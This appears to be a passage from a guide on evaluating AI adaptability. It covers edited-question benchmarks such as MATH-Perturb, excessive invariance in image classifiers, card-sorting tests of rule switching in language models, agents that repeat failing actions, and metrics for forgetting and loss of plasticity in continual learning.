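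The sentence-structure result comes closest to showing a system that ignores its input. The final phrase belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser got both versions right in 17.3% of cases, compared with the roughly 30% (0.647 × 0.460) expected if its successes on the two were unrelated. It tended to get one version right and the other wrong because it attached the phrase to the same word whatever the phrase contained.

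As Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, contrast sets can expose a failure but cannot prove competence. No one can write every possible edit, so a model with a perfect score may still fail on edits the set leaves out.

### One hundred questions in three versions

Suppose an evaluator takes 100 published multiple-choice questions. One asks for the average speed of a train that covers 150 km in three hours. A harmless rewording puts the same facts in a different order, and the answer is still 50 km/h. An answer-changing edit replaces three hours with two, so the answer becomes 75 km/h. Every version lists both speeds as options, so a system that has memorized the old answer can still choose it.

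System H has memorised the published answers and recognises the questions even after rewording. System J works out each answer. The table also includes the program that always picks option B. The right answers are spread evenly over the four options.

| Entrant | Originals right | Rewordings right | Edits right | Edits given the original's right answer | All three versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
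| System H | 90 | 88 | 5 | 87 | 3 |
| System J | 90 | 88 | 84 | 4 | 78 |
| Constant answer | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

H and J tie on the first two tests, with a retention ratio of 88/90 = 0.98 each, but J gets 79 more of the edited questions right. The fifth column shows that in 87 of its 95 errors on the edits, H chose the answer to the published question, which helps to explain its low score. If H had simply found the edited questions too hard, its wrong answers would probably have been scattered over the options.

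An evaluator should not count an answer as a success just because it changed. A program that guesses at random each time would change its answer on about 75 of the 100 edited questions but get only about 25 right.

### Image classifiers that were too stable

Researchers had spent years training image-recognition networks to keep the same label when someone altered a picture slightly. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that networks could also keep the same label when the object in the picture had changed. They called this excessive invariance.

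Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that can also be run backwards, with accuracy on ImageNet comparable to that of ordinary networks of the time. For each picture it produced a long list of numbers, only 1,000 of which determined the label. The researchers combined the 1,000 label numbers from one picture with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second one but had exactly the class scores of the first. By adjusting pixels step by step, they achieved nearly the same effect on ResNet-152, an ordinary network. They blame the standard training objective, which doesn't reward a network for using further evidence once a few features are enough to predict the label.

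These pictures were artificial, and the method put no limit on how much a picture could change. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out that without a limit such an attack is trivial, since any picture that a network misreads as an 8 would count as an altered 8. They therefore studied small changes to the handwritten digits in MNIST, and found a conflict between two kinds of error: excessive sensitivity, where a network changes its label although the digit is still the same, and excessive invariance, where it keeps its label although the digit has become another.

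Suppose changing a 3's pixels by up to 0.35, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, can turn it into a 5, while a different change of 0.5 leaves it a 3. A network that keeps its answer for all changes up to 0.5 must misread the first picture, while one that does so only up to 0.3 may misread the second. No limit rules out both errors, because distance in pixels does not match what people see. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that does match would be as hard as solving the recognition task.

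Researchers edited images of digits, by computer and by hand, and asked 40 people to label them. One network came with a mathematical proof that it would give the original, correct label to at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 computer edits within that limit, the network matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time. On 50 edits made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes of this size never alter the digit.

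Training networks for stability made them more likely to keep their answer when it should have changed. When an edit altered a few pixels and changed the digit, a network without this training agreed with people 80% of the time, while five networks with it agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone could then train strongly stable networks, so researchers could argue about how large the effect would be on ordinary photographs but could not measure it.

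### A method that no longer works

Changing the time in the train problem changes the answer but not the method, so a system that had memorised "speed equals distance over time" would still succeed. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a small edit makes the familiar method fail.

Twelve doctoral students edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. They edited each one twice, changing as little text as possible, and both edits changed the answer. The original method still worked after the simple edit but not after the hard one. Huang and colleagues tested 18 models and banned the use of code, because a short search program could solve many of the problems.

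| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The paper's headline drops, 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini, are measured from the simple edits to the hard ones. Measured from the original problems, they are 15.8 and 14.3. MetaMath has the smallest drop from simple to hard edits of all 18 models, 1.8 points, because it had already lost most of its score on the simple edits. It solved 32% of the originals from MATH's training split and 5% of those from the test split, but 7% and 8% after simple edits. One would expect this pattern from system H.

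The stronger models were not reciting answers. For 15 of the 18, fewer than a tenth of the errors on hard edits repeated the original problem's answer. Their wrong solutions are evidence that they had memorised methods. In one original problem, three of the ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit next to one another, which is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three speak in order, and the first must sit beside the second and the second beside the third. Of the 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices, 20 qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

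Huang and colleagues read 20 errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this kind of memorisation. With so few cases, the true share for o1-mini could easily be 20% or 60%. The mistakes were also intermittent. Claude solved the round-table problem in half of 20 attempts, and only 30% of its wrong answers came from falling back on the old problem. It seems able to solve the new problem but sometimes reverts to the old one out of habit.

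Showing models the original problem and its solution first helped nearly all of them on simple edits. On hard edits, it corrected some errors and caused others, for a net gain of less than five points in most cases.

### Results for newer models

The newest models named on MATH-Perturb's website, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, date from early 2025, so the benchmark's scores are not a guide to current systems. Much of the 2026 work on newer models uses harmless changes. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typing errors and added context lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy about as much as that of open-weight models. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) changes names and number formats in school mathematics problems. It counts a flip only when a model's answer goes from right to wrong, so a model that is always wrong has a flip count of zero.

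Two other 2026 studies do include changes that should alter the response. In *LANTERN* (2026), models coped fairly well with new answer formats but did much worse when the correct option was missing or the logic of the options no longer held. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that stronger models handled rewording well, but it argues that reliable reasoning also requires a model to refuse or flag a question that has no answer. Unanswerable questions are a useful addition to a directional test, since a system that always answers will get all of them wrong.

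These results suggest that newer models, too, handle surface changes more easily than changes that call for a different answer. But a missing option differs from a problem whose usual method no longer works, and none of the four studies shows how a 2026 model would do on MATH-Perturb's hard edits.

### When the edit is at fault

A low score on edited questions may reflect the edits rather than the system, most commonly because the new questions are harder. *MATH-Perturb* includes hard edits that require more advanced skills by design and gives no human scores for comparison, so part of each drop may come from difficulty that would lower any solver's score. *RIDE* (2025) rewrites competition problems to be harder and reports an average relative drop of 21.7%. It treats smaller drops as a sign of robustness, but a model with no memorised answers or methods could show as large a drop.

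Gardner and colleagues checked whether the edits had made the questions harder by taking some of their own tests, and nobody answered edits they had written themselves. On film reviews, people scored 94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after, while the model's score fell by 9.6 points. On Quoref, which tests who or what a passage refers to, people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so extra difficulty may account for almost half of the model's drop. An evaluator without human volunteers could write new problems that are as hard as the edited ones but don't resemble any published problem. If J scored 90 on the originals and 70 on the edits, a score of 70 on the new problems would mean that difficulty explained the whole drop, while a score of 85 would leave 15 points that needed another explanation.

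Labels also need checking, because a system that correctly keeps its answer is marked wrong if the key treats an edit as changing the answer when it didn't. *FaithformBench* (2026) used a language model to make steps in mathematical solutions invalid, and three other models judged that 97.8% of the 12,784 edits had worked, which leaves about 280 that had not. *ReverseMath* (2026) avoids much of this risk by hiding a number from the original problem, supplying the original answer and asking for the hidden number, which the evaluator already knows. A second model then checks that the new problem has only one solution and does not reveal it.

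For MATH-Perturb, a second annotator checked each answer, and Huang and colleagues reviewed every case where o1-mini's answer differed from the key. Any errors left in the key are ones that o1-mini and both annotators made.

Edits can also produce text that nobody would write. If a problem shares 12 apples among four children, changing four to five gives each child 2.4 apples. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a cautious procedure that changes exactly one number and skips years, fractions and ordinals such as "3rd". It edits only problems the model has already solved, and pairs each edited problem with a paraphrase that keeps the answer. The paraphrase is a useful control if it is about as awkward as the edit. If a system fails both, the wording may be the cause. If it passes the paraphrase but gives the old answer to the edited problem,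 it has probably missed the change.

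## Does the system drop a rule that has stopped working?

When an evaluator edits a question so that its answer changes, the system can read the change in the question. In many tasks, the question stays the same and only the results show that the old way of answering no longer works. For example, a manager may lower the limit on refunds from $50 to $30, and the only sign a refund program gets is that its approvals are rejected. If it is still approving $45 refunds after 20 rejections, it is stuck, even though those approvals would have been correct under the old limit.

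Psychologists have tested people for this kind of rigidity since the 1940s with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, and several teams have given it to language models. Their weights stay fixed during the test, so the models can adapt only by using the feedback in the conversation.

### Three ways to be half right

Four key cards stay in view throughout the test: one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. On each trial the evaluator shows another card, and the test-taker matches it to a key card. A card with one green cross, for example, matches the red triangle by number, the green stars by colour and the yellow crosses by shape. One of these features is the hidden rule, and the evaluator says only whether the choice was right. After five to ten right answers in a row, depending on the version, the rule changes without notice.

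The table follows three imaginary systems through eight trials. The rule changes from colour to shape after trial 4 for all three, so that they can be compared. Each entry gives the feature the system matched and the feedback it got.

| Trial | Card | Rule | System K | System L | System M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One green cross | Colour | Colour, right | Colour, right | Number, wrong |
| 2 | Three red circles | Colour | Colour, right | Number, wrong | Shape, wrong |
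| 3 | Two blue triangles | Colour | Colour, right | Colour, right | Colour, right |
| 4 | Four yellow stars | Colour | Colour, right | Shape, wrong | Colour, right |
| 5 | Two red crosses | Shape | Colour, wrong | Colour, wrong | Colour, wrong |
| 6 | One yellow circle | Shape | Colour, wrong | Shape, right | Number, wrong |
| 7 | Three green triangles | Shape | Colour, wrong | Number, wrong | Shape, right |
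| 8 | Four red stars | Shape | Colour, wrong | Shape, right | Shape, right |

All three are right half the time. K makes three perseverative errors, on trials 6 to 8. A perseverative error is a wrong response that keeps following a previously correct rule after feedback that the rule no longer works. K's mistake on trial 5 was unavoidable because it had no sign yet that the rule had changed.

L repeatedly drops a rule it has already found. On trials 2, 4 and 7, it stops using a feature immediately after feedback that the feature was correct. Psychologists call this set loss, or failure to maintain set.

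M's mistakes fall into the remaining category, other errors, which includes both wild guesses and sensible searching. M was searching, because it tried the features one at a time and kept the one that worked until it failed. If all three carried on in the same way, M would get every further card right and K would get none.

Three measures separate them:

- repeat rate after failure = failures followed by the same choice of rule / failures followed by another trial
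- abandonment rate after success = successes followed by a different rule / successes followed by another trial
- trials to recovery = trials from the first failure caused by the change to the start of a lasting run of right answers

| Measure | K | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Repeat rate after failure | 3/3 | 0/4 | 0/4 |
| Abandonment rate after success | 0/4 | 3/3 | 0/3 |
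| Trials to recovery | Not recovered | Not recovered | 2 |

Average recovery time can mislead when a system sometimes fails to recover. Suppose a system recovers in two trials after four of ten rule changes and never recovers after the other six. If the failures are left out, its average recovery time is two trials. A system that always recovers in five trials has a longer average, although it is far more useful. The evaluator should set a time limit and report the share of rule changes from which the system recovered in time.

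### A real pair with equal accuracy

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave the test to ten models. The easy version used three features and up to 64 trials. The hard version added background colour as a fourth feature and allowed up to 96 trials. A model completed a rule by giving five right answers in a row.

The perseverative rate is the share of trials on which a model followed a rule that feedback had ruled out since the last rule change. It counts only trials where at least one rule had been ruled out. The rule-loss rate is a model's error rate on trials after it has got three right in a row under one rule. Two models from the same developer had nearly the same accuracy on the hard text version.

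| Measure | GLM 4.5V | GLM 4.6V |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 18.4% | 17.5% |
| Perseverative rate | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Rule-loss rate | 0 | 0.43 |
| Rules completed, out of 8 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Trials needed for the first rule | 7 | 63 |

GLM 4.5V found the first rule as quickly as GPT-5. It gave about 18 correct answers in 96 trials, and 15 of them came from the rules it completed, so it was stuck for most of the session. GLM 4.6V rarely found a rule and tended to lose any it found. These are averages over a few widely varying runs, so the exact rates are uncertain.

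Both models scored below the 25% expected from picking key cards at random. This makes sense for GLM 4.5V because following the wrong rule can be worse than guessing, as when K got none of the last four cards right. GLM 4.6V's score may be partly due to how it formatted its answers. In another task from the same study, the software could not read about a quarter of its answers.

The easy version gave little sign of GLM 4.5V's problem. With three features it had 78.9% accuracy and a perseverative rate of 0.02.

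### Can language models match people?

*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) gave three models and 30 people a 64-trial version of the test, in which the rule changed after ten correct answers in a row. The models saw the cards as text or as images, and either answered directly or wrote out their reasoning first. Each model took the test ten times in every condition. The table gives averages for a few of the conditions.

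| Test-taker | Rules completed | Perseverative errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text, reasoning | 5.0 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text, direct answer | 0.5 | 15.9 | 22.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, text, reasoning | 4.8 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, images, direct answer | 0.1 | 1.7 | 40.0 |
| People | 4.7 | 6.9 | 2.8 |

The claim of human-level flexibility holds for models that reasoned in writing, and it holds best for text. But Gemini, answering directly from images, made the fewest perseverative errors in the table and completed only one rule in ten sessions. The rule changes only after a run of right answers, so a system that never finds a rule never encounters a change and has no old rule to keep applying. Hao and colleagues point this out, and they also warn that the low rate of rule loss in the direct-answer conditions reflects poor performance overall.

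*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people over 64 rounds of a task in which the rule changed after eight correct answers in a row. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than people did, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. The four models that beat people made more perseverative errors (applying the old rule after it had changed) than other errors, while people showed the opposite pattern.

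Even a perfect player would show this apparent rigidity, because both studies count the unavoidable first error after a change as perseverative. With three features and unambiguous cards, a perfect player makes that error, then has to choose between the two remaining features and picks the wrong one half the time. That averages one perseverative error and half an "other" error per change, a ratio of two to one. Likewise, about five of Claude's 6.3 perseverative errors in the table were unavoidable, because it completed five rules and met a change after each. An evaluator measuring rigidity should subtract the first error after every change.

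Unavoidable errors also limit accuracy. On the easy text version used by Haznitrama and colleagues, GPT-5 completed all six rules with 84% accuracy. That works out to between five and six errors in a session with five unannounced changes, so GPT-5 had almost no room to improve.

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that language models usually exceed normal human scores on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. But greater working memory was not associated with better results on other tests of mental control or on problem-solving benchmarks. The paper suggests that the models may lack cognitive flexibility and so have difficulty adapting when information changes. It adds that reasoning models may eventually overcome such weaknesses, but often have not yet done so fully.

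### Why the studies disagree

Differences between model generations cannot fully explain the results, because GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each performed very differently in two of the studies. In the study by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o completed an average of 0.3 rules when it answered directly from text. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, where the prompt listed all its earlier choices and their outcomes, it did better than most of the human participants.

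Written reasoning made the largest difference isolated so far. With the cards and rules unchanged, it raised the number of rules Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed from 0.5 to 5. But Qwen3-VL-235B used reasoning in the 2026 evaluation and still had 24% accuracy on the easy text version, with a perseverative rate of 0.73.

Showing a record of past trials seems to help somewhat. All the models tested by Haznitrama and colleagues could already see the whole conversation, but their scores tended to rise when the researchers added notes restating which feature the model had matched on recent turns and whether it was right. The rise was clearest on the hard image version (p = 0.052, just short of the usual threshold for significance). The 11 people in the study also improved, from 0.78 to 0.84, when they could see their past moves. Each rule scores five divided by the number of trials needed to complete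 it, or zero if it is left unfinished, and the reported score is the average over all the rules.

Using images instead of text hurt some models' performance but hardly affected others. On the easy version, Grok 4.1 Fast's accuracy fell from 84% with text to 43% with images, and its perseverative rate rose from 0 to 0.32. GPT-5 scored 83–84% in both formats. A model that misreads a blue card as green may choose the wrong key card while following the right rule, and the scoring software may then record a rule the model never used. Evaluators can check for misreading by asking the model to name the features of each card.

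Evaluators should also check that the model can apply each rule when told what it is. In *Cognitive Flexibility of Large Language Models*, Kennedy and Nowak (2024) found that some models failed to switch tasks within one conversation, although they succeeded at the same tasks in separate conversations. Without a separate test of each rule, evaluators could mistake an inability to sort by shape for a failure to stop sorting by colour.

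These results support conclusions only about particular models and set-ups. Several models from 2025 adapted about as well as the text version allows, while others from the same year did badly. Newer versions were not always better, as the two GLM models show. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models in the 2026 evaluation, now have successors, whose flexibility would have to be tested separately.

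### Has the model seen the test before?

The card sorting test is decades old, and descriptions of it are probably common in training data. A model might have learned from them that the rule changes after about ten right answers, and so try other rules at the first mistake.

Hao and colleagues disguised the test to see whether this mattered. In their "ALIEN" version, the model sorts alien star systems by the shape of the planets' orbits, the gas in the atmosphere and the number of moons. The results closely matched the original ones: scores were poor for direct answers and high for written reasoning. This is good evidence that the models were not repeating memorised material tied to coloured shapes. But the disguised test had the same logic, so a model that had learned the general pattern could still have applied it.

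Evaluators could also vary the length of the run before each change and include sessions in which the rule never changes. If a system drops a rule after ten successes without an error, it is predicting the change, and evaluators can learn little from its short recovery time about how it uses feedback.

The instructions also reveal a lot. People and models in the study by Li and colleagues knew that the rule could change. Haznitrama and colleagues listed the features in their prompt and explained that a wrong answer meant either a mistake or a new rule. The refund program in the opening example would get no such warning. Its task might also differ from card sorting in ways that matter. Across the ten models, scores on the hard text version correlated only weakly (0.24), and not statistically significantly, with scores on a benchmark for switching tasks mid-conversation.

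### Switching too readily

System N uses colour, number and shape in rotation, whatever the feedback. It never repeats a rule immediately after a failure, so its repeat rate is zero, the same as M's. But it is right only a third of the time, and its abandonment rate after success is 100%. N would also score poorly on the broader perseverative rate in the 2026 evaluation, because on about two-thirds of trials it goes back to a feature that feedback has already ruled out.

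Definitions of rule loss can miss this kind of behaviour. Hao and colleagues count a loss only after five right answers in a row, and the 2026 evaluation only after three. N and L never get two in a row, so neither would have any recorded losses. Counting every time a system abandons a rule after a success avoids this problem. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses this trial-by-trial definition.

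It works for them because every card shares at most one feature with any key card, so the feedback is unambiguous. Other versions include cards such as one red star, which matches the single red triangle in both number and colour. If the rule has just changed from colour to number, a system still sorting by colour will choose the red triangle and be told it is right. It has no reason to switch yet, so the evaluator should start counting recovery time only at the first card that reveals the change. Haznitrama and colleagues built hard versions with no ambiguous cards, with one at the start of each new rule, or with ambiguous cards from the second card onwards, but they report one set of results for the hard test as a whole.

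Feedback can also be unreliable. In another task used by Namazova and colleagues, a player chooses repeatedly between two options. For 50 trials the first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and then the odds reverse. The first option therefore fails 20% of the time before the reversal and 80% after it, four times as often. If there was a 2% chance that the odds had just reversed, one failure of the first option raises it to about 8%, two in a row to 25% and three to 57%. A sensible player would keep choosing the first option after two failures and switch after the third.

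A high repeat rate after failure is correct here. Before the reversal, a player who switches after every failure would choose the better option 80% of the time and win 68% of its trials, while a player who always chooses the better option would win 80%. A fair evaluation has to compare the system with a player that uses the same feedback well.

The researchers ran this task on Centaur, a language model that others had trained on data from 160 psychology experiments to imitate human choices. On average, it moved only weakly towards the better option after the reversal. In some runs, Centaur stayed with the first option to the end, while in others it switched between the two apparently at random, so the average describes individual runs poorly. These failures need different remedies, so evaluators should compute repeat and abandonment rates for each run before averaging them.

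### Agents that repeat a failing action

An agent can also get stuck repeating a failed action, such as requesting a file that does not exist. A search task from the 2026 evaluation makes such repeats easy to count. The model opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens, and whenever it finds one, another appears elsewhere. The hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds of token, and the model must find 24 tokens in at most 144 moves.

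A move counts as repeated if the model reopens a box it has already found empty and no new token has appeared since. This excludes repeats that could reasonably succeed. In the hard text version, GPT-5 repeated none of its roughly 56 moves, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 12 repeats in 78 moves and GLM 4.6V averaged 32 in 129. Results for the latter two varied widely, with standard deviations greater than the averages. Adding notes about which boxes the model had opened did not reliably reduce repeats, which fell from 10 to 4 for o4-mini but rose from less than 1 to 26 for Qwen3-VL-235B.

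When the researchers showed the boxes as an image with accompanying text, neither GPT-5 nor GLM 4.5V repeated a move. GPT-5 found all 24 tokens in about 59 moves. GLM 4.5V found none in 144, because about 110 of its answers were unreadable and the rest named boxes that did not exist. Haznitrama and colleagues account for this by multiplying the share of tokens found by the share of valid moves that were free of avoidable errors, so a model that finds nothing scores zero.

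Counting exact repeats can also miss the same mistake made in different forms. In the same condition, Grok 4.1 Fast made only one repeated move on average, but about 121 of its 144 moves named boxes that were not in the picture. An agent that asks for "report.csv", then "Report.csv", then "report (1).csv" may likewise be making one mistake. Evaluators could count failures with the same cause as well as identical actions.

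For agents that use tools, the repeat rate has to account for the error message. Retrying after a timeout is reasonable, and in the fault tests by Rabanser and colleagues a retry could succeed. After "file not found", the same request will fail again unless something has changed. A useful rate therefore covers only failures that rule out the action. It is the share of those failures after which the agent made an equivalent request before anything relevant had changed.

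An evaluator can measure recovery by planting a fault in tasks the agent is known to solve. Suppose agent R solves 40 of 50 tasks and agent S solves five. The evaluator renames a file that each task needs but leaves a directory listing where the agent could find the new name. R still finishes 30 of its 40 tasks, taking a median of three extra steps, while S finishes all five with one extra step. S has the better recovery rate, 100% against 75%, and the shorter recovery time, but R completes six times as many tasks with the fault in place.

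## Is a system keeping up over time, or has it stopped learning?

The language models that sorted cards could adapt only within a conversation. Other systems, like the shop's demand forecaster, keep training after release. When such a system's accuracy stays low, evaluators usually need a reference model trained for the new condition to tell whether the system has stopped learning or its task has become too hard.

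### Learners that meet one task after another

Researchers in continual learning train a system on a sequence of tasks and keep testing it on the earlier ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, record the results in a table. Each entry R_{i,j} is the accuracy on task j after the system has trained on tasks 1 to i. Average accuracy comes from the last row of the table:

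ACC = (1/T) · Σ_j R_{T,j},

where T is the number of tasks. Backward transfer is the effect of later training on earlier tasks:

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ_{j<T} (R_{T,j} − R_{j,j}).

A negative value means that the system got worse at tasks it had already learned. (They also define forward transfer, which is how much better than an untrained network the system does on a task just before training on it.)

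Suppose learners L and S each train on three two-class tasks, for which the chance level is 50%.

| Accuracy (%) | L, task 1 | L, task 2 | L, task 3 | S, task 1 | S, task 2 | S, task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | – | – | 52 | – | – |
| After training on task 2 | 84 | 88 | – | 52 | 51 | – |
| After training on task 3 | 80 | 82 | 86 | 52 | 51 | 50 |

L lost ten points on task 1 and six on task 2, so its backward transfer is −8. S lost nothing and has a backward transfer of 0, although it never learned any of the tasks.

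Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure forgetting from the highest accuracy the system ever had on a task, instead of its accuracy just after training on it:

forgetting on task j = max_{i<T} R_{i,j} − R_{T,j}.

In their example, accuracy on one task rises from 70% to 80%, then falls to 60% and 50%. Forgetting is 30 points, the drop from the peak, but backward transfer shows a loss of only 20 points because it is measured from the initial 70%. For L and S, the two measures differ only in sign, and average forgetting is 8 points for L and 0 for S.

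Chaudhry and colleagues add a measure that exposes S. Intransigence is how far a system falls short of a reference model on a task it has just learned:

I_k = a*_k − R_{k,k},

where a*_k is the accuracy on task k of a reference model that has trained on the data from all k tasks together. If the reference model scores 91%, 90% and 89% on the three tasks, the results are as follows.

| Measure | L | S |
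|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy at the end | 82.7% | 51% |
| Backward transfer | −8 points | 0 points |
| Average forgetting | 8 points | 0 points |
| Mean intransigence | 2 points | 39 points |

S shows another floor effect, since it has almost nothing to forget. Low intransigence is not enough either, because a system could learn every task well and then forget it all when the next one began.

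Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend using backward transfer to choose between models with similar average accuracy, and an evaluator who follows that rule would never prefer S to L. Their results show why the models' accuracy needs to be similar. They trained several systems on 20 tasks, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. One system used a separate small network for each task, so later training could not affect earlier tasks and backward transfer was zero by design. After one pass through the data, its average accuracy was only 56%. Their own method reached 86%, with a backward transfer of +5 points.

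Backward transfer can get worse when a system learns better. When a single network made five passes through each task's data instead of one, its backward transfer fell from −8 to −40 points, and its final average accuracy fell from 53% to 43%. But its accuracy just after learning each task, estimated by adding the losses back, rose from about 61% to 81%, so it had more accuracy to lose.

A system's score also depends on whether the evaluator tells it which task each test picture comes from. Chaudhry and colleagues describe a sequence of five tasks, each with two of the ten digits. A system that is told the task has to choose between only two digits and can get 50% by guessing. Otherwise it has to choose among all ten. If every task had only one possible label, naming the task would give away the answer, and a system that had learned nothing could score 100%.

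### Losing the ability to learn

L fell short of the reference model by one point on the first task, two on the second and three on the third. Three tasks are too few to establish a trend, but if the gap kept growing over hundreds of tasks, L would be losing plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks. Forgetting affects old tasks instead, and a system can have either problem without the other. In the accuracy table, forgetting appears as a drop in accuracy down a column, while loss of plasticity appears as a drop along the diagonal, provided the tasks are equally hard.

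In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a series of equally hard tasks, each with two classes from ImageNet to tell apart. A network might learn to tell cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The 1,000 classes give about half a million pairs. Because difficulty stayed the same, any fall in accuracy on new tasks had to come from the network. Accuracy reached 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task, networks with standard training were only slightly better than a simple linear network, or worse. The decline appeared with many network designs and training settings.

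In another experiment, the task did become harder, as a network learned to recognise five classes of small pictures, then ten, and so on up to 100. It continued to train on the old classes, so the experiment measured plasticity and not forgetting. Accuracy would have fallen anyway as the number of classes grew, so Dohare and colleagues compared the network at each stage with a new one trained from scratch on the same classes. The older network did better at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

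They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps. A standard learning algorithm did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Better algorithms lost ground at each change and then recovered, so their performance curves had a sawtooth shape. When friction stayed constant, the standard algorithm improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. An evaluator who looked only at the later steps would see very steady results.

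Other training methods continued to succeed, so the tasks were still learnable. Continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of little-used units to random values at each step, removed the shortfall in the 100-class experiment. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, helped in many cases.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) later tested whether language models have the same problem in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained eight models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the table that represents words. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens (pieces of text) per language, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how fast it learned, and threw the copy away. They used the same language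 for every test because some languages are harder to learn than others.

Their measure was the area under the curve of the copy's prediction error during this training. A smaller area means faster learning. They reported the change since the first cycle:

change after cycle k = 100 · (AUC_k / AUC_1 − 1).

Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, while the one with 83 million parameters declined only after the seventh. The largest model improved by more than 1.5% at first, presumably because knowing other languages helped. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when the eight languages were mixed throughout training, so abrupt task changes are not the only cause.

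Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula for when the decline starts:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269,

where T is the number of five-billion-token blocks and P the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with one billion parameters, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This is an extrapolation from eight models, the largest less than a third of that size, and two of the eight fit the line poorly. The effect was also small enough that differences between languages often hid it.

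Measuring each model against its own first cycle makes sense when models differ in capacity, but it has the same weakness as the retention ratio. A model that learned no Vietnamese after any cycle would have the same area every time and a change of 0%. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, similarly repeats a task several times and compares the reward in each repetition with the reward in the first. An agent that earned the same tiny reward each time would show no loss. In both cases, the evaluator also needs to report how well the system learned in absolute terms.

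A system can also keep fitting its current training data but lose the ability to apply what it has learned to unseen data. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) calls the ability to fit training data trainability and the ability to handle unseen data generalisability. A network might reach 99% on its training pictures for the 500th task but only 60% on new pictures of the same classes, so it would still be trainable but of little use. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports a severe case on a language task, where a small model's score on unseen text fell to 20% after 50 tasks. L2 regularisation did not prevent this, although it had often helped Dohare and colleagues.

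### Can an evaluator look inside the network instead?

Training a probe or a reference model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for internal signs of lost plasticity. Two common ones are the average size of the weights and the share of dormant units, which are units with very little activity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that neither reliably tracked the loss of plasticity. In the model with 53 million parameters, the weights grew steadily over the first seven cycles while its ability to learn Vietnamese improved. The model with 12 million parameters lost the most plasticity, but its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle even as its learning kept getting worse.

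Newer indicators may do better. *Local Redundancy* (2026) proposes a measure derived from data compression theory. Over thousands of image tasks, it correlated more closely with accuracy on future tasks than weight size or dormant units did. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues) offers an explanation for why networks stop learning. Before a network fails to learn a new task, the error surface that training tries to descend loses most of its useful curvature, so training has little to guide it.

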